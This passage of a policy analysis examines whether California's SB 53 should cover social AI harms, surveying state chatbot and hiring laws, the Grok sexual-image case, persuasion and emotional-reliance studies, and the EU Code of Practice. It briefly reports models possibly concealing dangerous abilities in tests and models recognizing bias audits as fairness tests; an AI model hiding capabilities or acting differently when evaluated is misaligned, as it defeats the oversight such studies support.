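In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected to the repeal because it said the new act removes many important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the industries likely to make these decisions. EPIC also noted that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so people can't sue a company for violating it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix any fixable problem before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work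 in the first year, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time.

Supporters of the change had answers to some of this. The AI industry, and eventually the White House, had criticised the 2024 act for the breadth of its duties. A small firm that bought hiring software might have had to write a risk programme and an impact assessment for a tool it didn't build and couldn't inspect. The replacement also removes much of what xAI and the federal government were suing over, and EPIC accepts that this may end some or all of their claims. The new act is also wider in one respect. Davis Polk notes that a decision now only has to "relate to" someone's access to a job or service, whereas the old act required a legal or similarly significant effect.

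Colorado's new act replaces the test of whether a system is "high-risk" with one of how it affected a particular decision. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), an article on the business news site PYMNTS, describes the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is partly right, but the act doesn't require anyone to measure discrimination, the outcome that most worried the legislature in 2024.

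Businesses have still not accepted the replacement law as it stands. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft rules went beyond the statute. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. At about the same time, EPIC and two other consumer groups told the state that the drafts would let deployers avoid responsibility. A law that regulates uses can therefore meet as much resistance as one that regulates models, and Colorado dropped its law's assessment duties before anyone had to carry them out.

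### Laws on chatbots

Colorado passed a second law in May 2026, the Chatbot Safety Act (House Bill 26-1263), that comes closer to what critics of SB 53 want. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it applies to general-purpose chatbots offered to the public, so it should cover the frontier developers' best-known products as well as companion apps.

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a chatbot operator must estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to an AI, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The operator must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. It must also report to the attorney general every year, and the report can include whatever measurements the attorney general thinks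 necessary to judge whether the safeguards work.

If the attorney general asked for such a report to cover how often the suicide procedure failed to recognize a person in danger, every operator would have to find out. But the duty concerns how well the safeguards work, and a chatbot could pass every check while its adult users slowly withdrew from their friends. The protection against emotional dependence applies only to minors. The reports also come after release, when people have already been using the product for up to a year.

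California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it may include some general assistants, although it excludes customer service bots and most video game characters. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They can't let the chatbot talk to users unless they have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

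From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean either that a chatbot attracts or creates a lot of distress or that its detector works well. Unlike Colorado's acts on automated decisions, SB 243 lets an injured person sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is higher.

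New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, before the state had settled the final text of the RAISE Act. The companion law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. It covers adults as well as children, but it doesn't require operators to study how the relationship affects them.

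All three laws apply regardless of the model's size, so they also cover small companies with weak models. Laws on uses can also bind developers, since companies such as OpenAI operate the chatbots they build. The three laws require known safeguards against known dangers, above all suicide. A company that suspected a new kind of harm, such as a chatbot's growing tendency to confirm users' delusions, would have no clear duty under these laws to investigate before the next release.

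### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

New York City required something like an impact assessment before any of these laws did. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers and employment agencies from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

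The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. In the earlier example, the software selected 40% of the men and 28% of the women, so the women's impact ratio would be 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. Under federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 has long been a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though publishing it would give rejected applicants useful evidence.

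Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer ignored the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

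In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office called the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city had relied mainly on complaints and received few, which is unsurprising because applicants may not know that software rejected them.

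A duty to assess discrimination achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. Adding discrimination to the list of harms in SB 53 may therefore not be enough to produce good reports. The same evidence counts against the claim that existing laws on particular uses already cover the harm, because the law that came closest to requiring proof has produced very little of it.

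Other employment laws require no such audit. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic. It also requires them to notify people when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. In 2025, California's civil rights regulator adopted rules confirming that the state's ban on employment discrimination applies to automated systems. The rules require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require testing for bias, but they encourage it, because an employer's testing or failure to test can count as evidence if someone sues.

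### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy rules on automated decisions come closest to filling the gap. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people will have to tell them in advance and explain how the system works. Businesses will generally also have to let people either opt out or appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt if they work as intended without unlawful discrimination. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's.

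The same rules require a business to complete a risk assessment before it starts using personal data in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy. These uses include making significant decisions with automated systems and training those systems. For activities already under way when the rules took effect, the business has until the end of 2027. Discrimination is one of the possible harms it can consider. This requirement is the only general duty among these laws to assess slow-building harm beforehand, and it can apply to a developer that trains a hiring tool on people's data as well as to an employer that uses one.

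However, California's rules cover far fewer decisions than they seem to. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a system counts only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Software that ranks people is outside the rules if a manager understands the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the result. The ranking could still strongly influence what the manager decides. Colorado's act would apply in that case, because it covers tools that merely help with a decision.

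The assessments also stay mostly private. A business must certify to California's privacy regulator that it has done them and supply copies if the regulator asks, but it doesn't have to publish summaries like those SB 53 requires for catastrophic risk. Outside researchers therefore have no such summaries to use in comparing how two companies tested for discrimination.

### The Grok images

Defenders of a narrow SB 53 rely partly on laws written for AI, but they can also point to general laws on fraud, injury, privacy and sexual abuse, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. In January 2026, the nonconsensual sexual images that people made with Grok, one of the cases that Gomez and colleagues studied, tested these general laws in practice.

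California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. SB 53 doesn't cover such images, and the letter relied on four older kinds of law:

- a section of the Civil Code that lets people sue over sexually explicit images made of them without consent;
- the criminal laws on sexual images of children;
- a criminal law on distributing intimate images without consent;
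- the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices.

The civil law was a good fit partly because the legislature had just strengthened it. Since 1 January 2026 it has also applied to anyone who knowingly facilitates such images or recklessly helps others make them, so a company can be liable even when its users type the requests. This supports Newsom's argument for specific laws on specific harms, because California had already written a law about the problem and could use it against the developer within weeks.

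None of these laws had required xAI to test whether Grok would produce such images before it released the feature. A handful of employees could have done so in an afternoon by trying the obvious requests. xAI faced legal action only after many people had become victims, and a demand to stop doesn't remove the copies that others have saved. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this also helps only once an image exists.

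Individual victims may find it harder to use the law than a state does. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued Musk's company xAI in January over images that she said Grok had made of her. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that she had breached its terms of service by suing in New York. In April she was asking the Texas court to dismiss that suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying". Facing a second suit in another state might have led a victim with fewer resources to drop her case.

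The images were also unusually easy to deal with because each had an identifiable victim, anyone could see what was wrong with it, and the chatbot posted many of them in public. If Grok had instead made its users slightly more hostile to their neighbours, nobody would have had an image to send to the attorney general.

### Which harms remain uncovered

Mass persuasion is mostly outside these laws. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people into thinking it is human. That law binds the person who uses the bot, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot that is disclosed as an AI, even if it changes millions of opinions. Job losses are covered even less. General labour law usually requires employers to give notice of large layoffs, but none of the laws described here requires a developer to estimate how many jobs its model might replace.

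The table lists the main harms and laws. "Release" means when a developer first makes a model available, which can be long before an employer or other business starts using it.

| Harm | Law | Who is bound | Assessment required before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Discrimination in jobs, housing, lending and similar decisions | Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | Mainly deployers; developers supply documentation | No |
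| The same | California privacy rules | Businesses that use automated decisions or train systems to make them | Sometimes, if the business trains a system for such decisions; otherwise before use |
| Discrimination in hiring | New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | No, but an audit before use |
| Discrimination at work | Illinois employment law; California civil rights rules | Mainly employers | No |
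| Emotional dependence and self-harm | California SB 243; New York companion law; Colorado Chatbot Safety Act from 2027 | Operators, often also the developer | No |
| Sexual images made without consent | California civil, criminal and unfair competition law | People who make or share them, and some who help | No |
| Mass persuasion | California bot law, for undisclosed bots | People who use the bots | No |
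| Job losses | None specific to AI | – | No |
| Many institutions relying on one flawed model | None | – | No |

The last two rows are empty, and the row for mass persuasion is nearly empty. A legislature could not easily hold any single user responsible for these harms. A hospital that adopts the same model as every other hospital has done nothing wrong, and neither has an employer that replaces three clerks with software. Laws on particular uses work best where an identifiable business makes a decision about an identifiable person.

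Several laws now address discrimination and emotional dependence, and some of them bind developers. Most require notices, safeguards or compensation. The main exception is California's privacy rules, which require risk assessments but would not make a frontier developer assess a general-purpose model that it had not trained for decisions about people.

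## Whether interaction and societal harms can be tested before release, and who tests them now

Laws on particular uses of AI rarely require a frontier developer to look for slow-building harm before releasing a general-purpose model. Adding this requirement to SB 53 would achieve little if nobody could detect the harm before release, and would be unnecessary if developers already looked for it and published their findings.

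### What a developer can learn before release

A capability test measures how a model answers a tester's prompts, but not how people respond to those answers. Researchers can test that with a controlled study, in which they randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a chatbot, or to a chatbot and some alternative, and measure something such as loneliness or political opinion before and after. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck probably comes from the chatbot. A company can run such a study on an unreleased model, but the study may miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a mental health crisis in one in 10,000 users each month, a month-long trial with 2,000 users would have about an 18% chance of including a single case.

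A population estimate, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, covers everyone who uses a system, so it requires real users. Before release, a developer can only forecast the figure, by multiplying the effect it found in a study by the number of people it expects the model to reach. Forecasts of job losses are even less reliable, because a developer can test whether its model does a bookkeeper's tasks but not whether firms will respond by dismissing bookkeepers or by taking on more clients.

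A gradual release is a compromise in which the company gives the new model to 1% of its users, compares them with the rest for a few weeks, and then decides whether to release it more widely.

### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in the first three of four experiments, which together included 18,978 conversations. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

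| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

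Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that most of the change in opinion had faded. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Measuring opinions only right after the conversation would have overstated the AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold.

A persuasion test can also mislead because people rarely debate a chatbot in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

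The open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

A chatbot's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it affects each of them. If 50 million voters used a chatbot that covertly argued for one side, and the 1-point effect held, about 500,000 of them would change their answer. Open conversations would change more answers only if at least 2.4 million people, or about 5% of the users, had one. This forecast makes the doubtful assumption that one economic policy and one purpose-built chatbot represent all the others. A developer making such a forecast before release would have to make similar assumptions.

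Persuasion tests can at least show differences between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in survey experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. A company could include a comparison like this in a release report, even without knowing how many elections the difference might affect.

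*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use the technology. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But covert persuasion is hard to see from outside, and the companies that have the conversation records are in the best position to check for it.

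### Emotional reliance

Short tests tend to overstate the lasting effect of persuasion and can miss emotional reliance altogether. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, behave more warmly or more coldly towards users. They used a steering vector, an adjustable pattern added to the model's internal calculations. At a setting of 0 the model was unchanged, at 1 it did the most to build a relationship with the user, and at −1 it was coldest.

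In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. Their attachment grew over the same period, and each week they reported feeling sadder when the conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, even though they felt less and less understood. After a month, people who had used a warm version were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect after a single conversation.

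The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's mental health or social lives. But for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that asked users for ratings after one conversation would have found that the product was popular but missed this pattern. Developers typically use such ratings to train their chatbots.

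Part of the study suggests a quicker check than running a four-week trial before every release. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models and had another model score how much each one tried to build a relationship. The median model released in 2025 matched the altered Llama with the dial at 0.28, while attachment was highest at about 0.5. A developer could run the same prompts on an unreleased model to see whether it was moving towards that peak. The check would work only if people reacted to the new model as they did to Llama, so somebody would have to repeat the full trial from time to time.

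OpenAI has already helped to run a four-week study of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

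Researchers can also study the effect by taking AI away from people who already use it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). The difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again.

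About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. They seem to have become less lonely partly because they asked colleagues and friends for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A developer that tested only romantic or therapeutic conversations would have missed this. The effect was also larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, and nobody has used an unreleased model for long. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or general wellbeing. Because the software blocked all the main assistants, the result doesn't show how much any one company's model contributed.

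Some evidence takes even longer to gather. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is weak evidence that companionship caused the lower wellbeing, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion and 63% of the first group did not return. Even a better study would take a year to measure these effects, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

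### Bias in hiring

Bias is easier to test before release, because a tester can give a model two job applications that are identical except for the applicants' names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 such pairs and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a difference equal to 2.12% of all pairs. This was slightly larger than the gap of 1.6 percentage points, in the same direction, that a field experiment had found among large American employers. Every later model that Gao and colleagues tested either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. A developer that assumed its new model had the old model's bias could have corrected it in the wrong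 direction.

The result can also depend on how the tester asks the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. They varied whether the model rated applicants one at a time, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four of them. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

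When all four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These ties reveal little about how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical, so Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned, unprompted, that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

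Developers can run a cheap bias test before release, but a good result doesn't show that the hiring software an employer builds on the model is unbiased. The employer may ask for a ranking when the developer tested ratings, or include photographs when the developer tested only names. This supports the defenders' point that employers must test their own systems. But employers would still benefit from knowing about a bias the developer has found in the model, and the developer can run the basic test once for all its customers.

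### Tests for catastrophic risk are indirect too

Tests for social harms only approximate what happens in real life, but so do tests for catastrophic risk, so this limitation is not a reason to treat only social harms as too hard to assess. A company cannot ethically find out whether its model would help someone kill people with a virus, so it asks the model questions about virology or watches volunteers attempt harmless parts of the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the indicators that should trigger safeguards as "measurable proxies" for risk, and warns that models might conceal dangerous abilities, which would make a capability test misleading.

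Persuasion studies are more direct than virology tests in one respect. They measure changes in people's opinions and the money people give to charity, while a virology test measures only one of the things an attacker would need.

Defenders of the narrow definition have a better argument, which is that developers can rule out some of the dangers it covers before release. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen, it probably can't guide a beginner through an attack, and the developer can release it with some confidence about that danger. Developers can't rule out harmful persuasion in the same way, because every capable chatbot changes some people's minds, often for good reasons. A test can measure how persuasive a model is, but not whether it is too persuasive.

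This is a strong argument against banning models that fail a persuasion test, but SB 53 mostly requires assessment and disclosure. A company can report that a 14-minute conversation moves opinion by 14 points, and that the effect falls to 2 points after several months, without deciding how much persuasion is acceptable. Developers have not set precise limits for catastrophic risk either. Stelling and colleagues gave every company they assessed a score below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

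### How much developers report about social impact

Developers reported little about their models' social harms before SB 53 took effect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report or source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation properly.

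Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found many of the outside sources by searching for studies of these subjects. But the developers' average is low even without the comparison, since a score of 1 meant only a vague mention.

The scores for four of the largest developers varied widely:

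| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Working conditions | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

These are averages over several years of releases, and reporting on some subjects has declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023.

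In ten interviews, people who worked for developers explained some of the gaps. One called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies don't report environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. Ten people can't speak for the industry, but these remarks fit the scores. Sensitive content, which can embarrass a company quickly, got the most consistent attention.

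The scores measure what developers published, so a company that tested for bias but kept the results to itself would score 0. They don't measure the quality of the tests. The study also left out effects on people and society that depend on how people use a model, so it doesn't show how often developers test for persuasion or emotional reliance.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. A university can test a released model for bias, as the hiring studies did, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. It also can't find out how much electricity a developer used for training, or how much the developer paid its data workers, unless the developer discloses this.

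### Which risks companies put in their frameworks

Before SB 53, companies' voluntary frameworks focused on catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

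Most companies scored close to zero for trying to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on categories they had chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking. Nobody can list all slow-building harms beforehand, so a developer that only asks whether its model helps with known weapons is unlikely to notice that long conversations make some users delusional.

In an early version of its framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The 15 April version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

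OpenAI's updated framework required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and novel, and its harm to be immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion is measurable, and the experiments suggest that cheap, expert-level persuasion is new. Immediate or irreversible harm is much harder to show when most of a conversation's effect disappears within a year. Like SB 53's single-incident test, this criterion makes slow, reversible harms difficult to include, however many people they affect.

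Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion, while others praised the clearer risk categories. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its rules on political use and by watching for misuse after release. Those measures may catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but they are less likely to reveal that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one before millions of people use it.

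Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. It defines this as the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models also includes harmful manipulation. Two leading companies thus reached different conclusions about the same risk within about five months. At the time, no American law on frontier models required either of them to test for it.

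### Whether SB 53 affects voluntary testing

If a large developer uses a system card published since 1 January 2026 as its transparency report, SB 53 requires the sections on catastrophic risk but not those on bias, flattery, persuasion, self-harm or emotional reliance.

Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether SB 53 displaces this voluntary work, encourages it or has no effect on it, though there are plausible reasons to expect each result.

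Testing for catastrophic risk could crowd out testing for interaction and societal harms because the same people often do both. If a team has two weeks before a release, and a missing catastrophic risk summary could cost the company up to $1 million, it will finish that summary before it starts testing for persuasion. A company might also keep a promise about emotional reliance out of its frontier AI framework in case the state tried to enforce it. The interviewee who listed regulation among the few reasons for running evaluations gives this theory some support.

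The law could also help, because it makes a company publish a document with every new frontier model and employ people who know how to test one. Adding a page on bias then takes relatively little extra work. Readers who find such a page in one company's system card may ask why a competitor's card has none.

Companies' actions in 2025 don't establish whether a law on catastrophes affects voluntary testing for other harms. OpenAI dropped persuasion, and Google DeepMind added manipulation, before Newsom signed SB 53. In October, a month after the signing, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. This shows that a company can expand its voluntary testing while preparing for a law on catastrophes. But chatbot companies were also facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which probably gave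 OpenAI a stronger reason to act than SB 53 did.

A researcher could get closer to an answer by scoring system cards from 2026 the way Reuel and colleagues scored earlier ones. If the average score for bias fell from 1.0 to 0.7 at companies SB 53 covers, and from 0.6 to 0.5 at companies it doesn't, the extra fall of 0.2 might be an effect of the law.

Even then, the researcher could study only a handful of large frontier developers, and the scores can change sharply without any new law. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the average score for bias in developers' reports rose from 0.32 to 1.09, partly because different companies released models. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on the same day as SB 53, so if developers began to publish more tests of conversations about suicide in 2026, either law could be the reason.

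## Whether a wider duty could be written, passed and upheld

Companies can measure some of a model's effects on its users before release, but a legislature might still be unable to require them to. It would have to define the harms clearly enough for a company to know what to test, and find the votes to pass the bill. The law would then have to survive lawsuits and federal attempts to override it. Supporters of the narrow definition can argue that SB 53 exists because it required so little, and that a bill covering persuasion or discrimination would have failed at one of these steps.

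### The European Union's definition

The European Union has already written a wider duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

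The definition has no minimum number of deaths and no single-incident test, so it could cover both the 60 suicides and the million rejected job applicants in the earlier examples. The act also covers more models. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. A Claude model that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train could therefore be covered in Europe but not in California.

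The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" limit the definition more than the list of harms suggests. As in the marginal risk argument, a developer could say that simpler software already discriminates, so the harm isn't specific to advanced models. A critic could answer that a capable chatbot lets thousands of small employers automate a task they would never have bought special software for, and that automation on this scale is new.

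A phrase like "society as a whole" also doesn't tell a company which tests to run. The EU dealt with this through a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks from their most capable models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
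- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The Code's first three risks are close to SB 53's listed conduct. The fourth, harmful manipulation, means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A campaign that changed a million people's opinions in separate conversations could count. The Code answers one drafting objection because it names a harm that builds up across many people and requires companies to look for it.

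### How much social assessment the Code compels

Under the Code, a company also lists other risks its model might pose to the interests that the AI Act protects. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic by considering features such as whether the risk grows with the model's abilities or number of users, and whether the harm would be hard to reverse. Only the risks it judges systemic and the four named risks need a full assessment.

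A company following this procedure might list emotional dependence as a risk to public mental health. One member of its team could point out that hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot and that the harm develops too slowly for them to notice. Another could reply that Kirk and colleagues produced growing attachment in people using Llama-3.1-70B, a much less capable model, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. If the company accepted the reply, it could stop there without running a four-week trial, though it would have to be ready to defend its answer to the EU's AI Office.

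In practice, the Code guarantees a full assessment of only one slow-building harm, manipulation. That is still more than SB 53 requires, since companies in California don't have to consider such harms at all. But when the Code's drafters had to turn a very broad definition into specific tests, they ended up with three catastrophes and manipulation. An American legislature that copied the EU's wording without naming particular harms might get little more than the current laws provide.

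It might also get less public information. Companies that sign the Code send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 covers fewer harms but requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duty on manipulation, and objected to other parts, particularly those on copyright. This suggests that the duty on manipulation was not its main objection. The AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

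The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether the Commission will challenge a company that lists a social risk and then decides it isn't systemic.

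The Code weakens the cost argument against a wider American law. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to assess manipulation for Europe. If California required them to publish a summary of that work, they would have more to write but few new tests to run.

### Utah's combined bill

The Utah Legislature considered a more specific way to widen a frontier AI law. Its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, defined catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's law does. The bill also added "child safety risk" as a separate category and used the term "covered risk" for both.

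A child safety risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's chatbot would behave towards a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. These harms counted even if they resulted from self-harm. The definition set no minimum number of victims, so a risk to one child at a time was enough. The duty covered chatbots that the developer itself operated, that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

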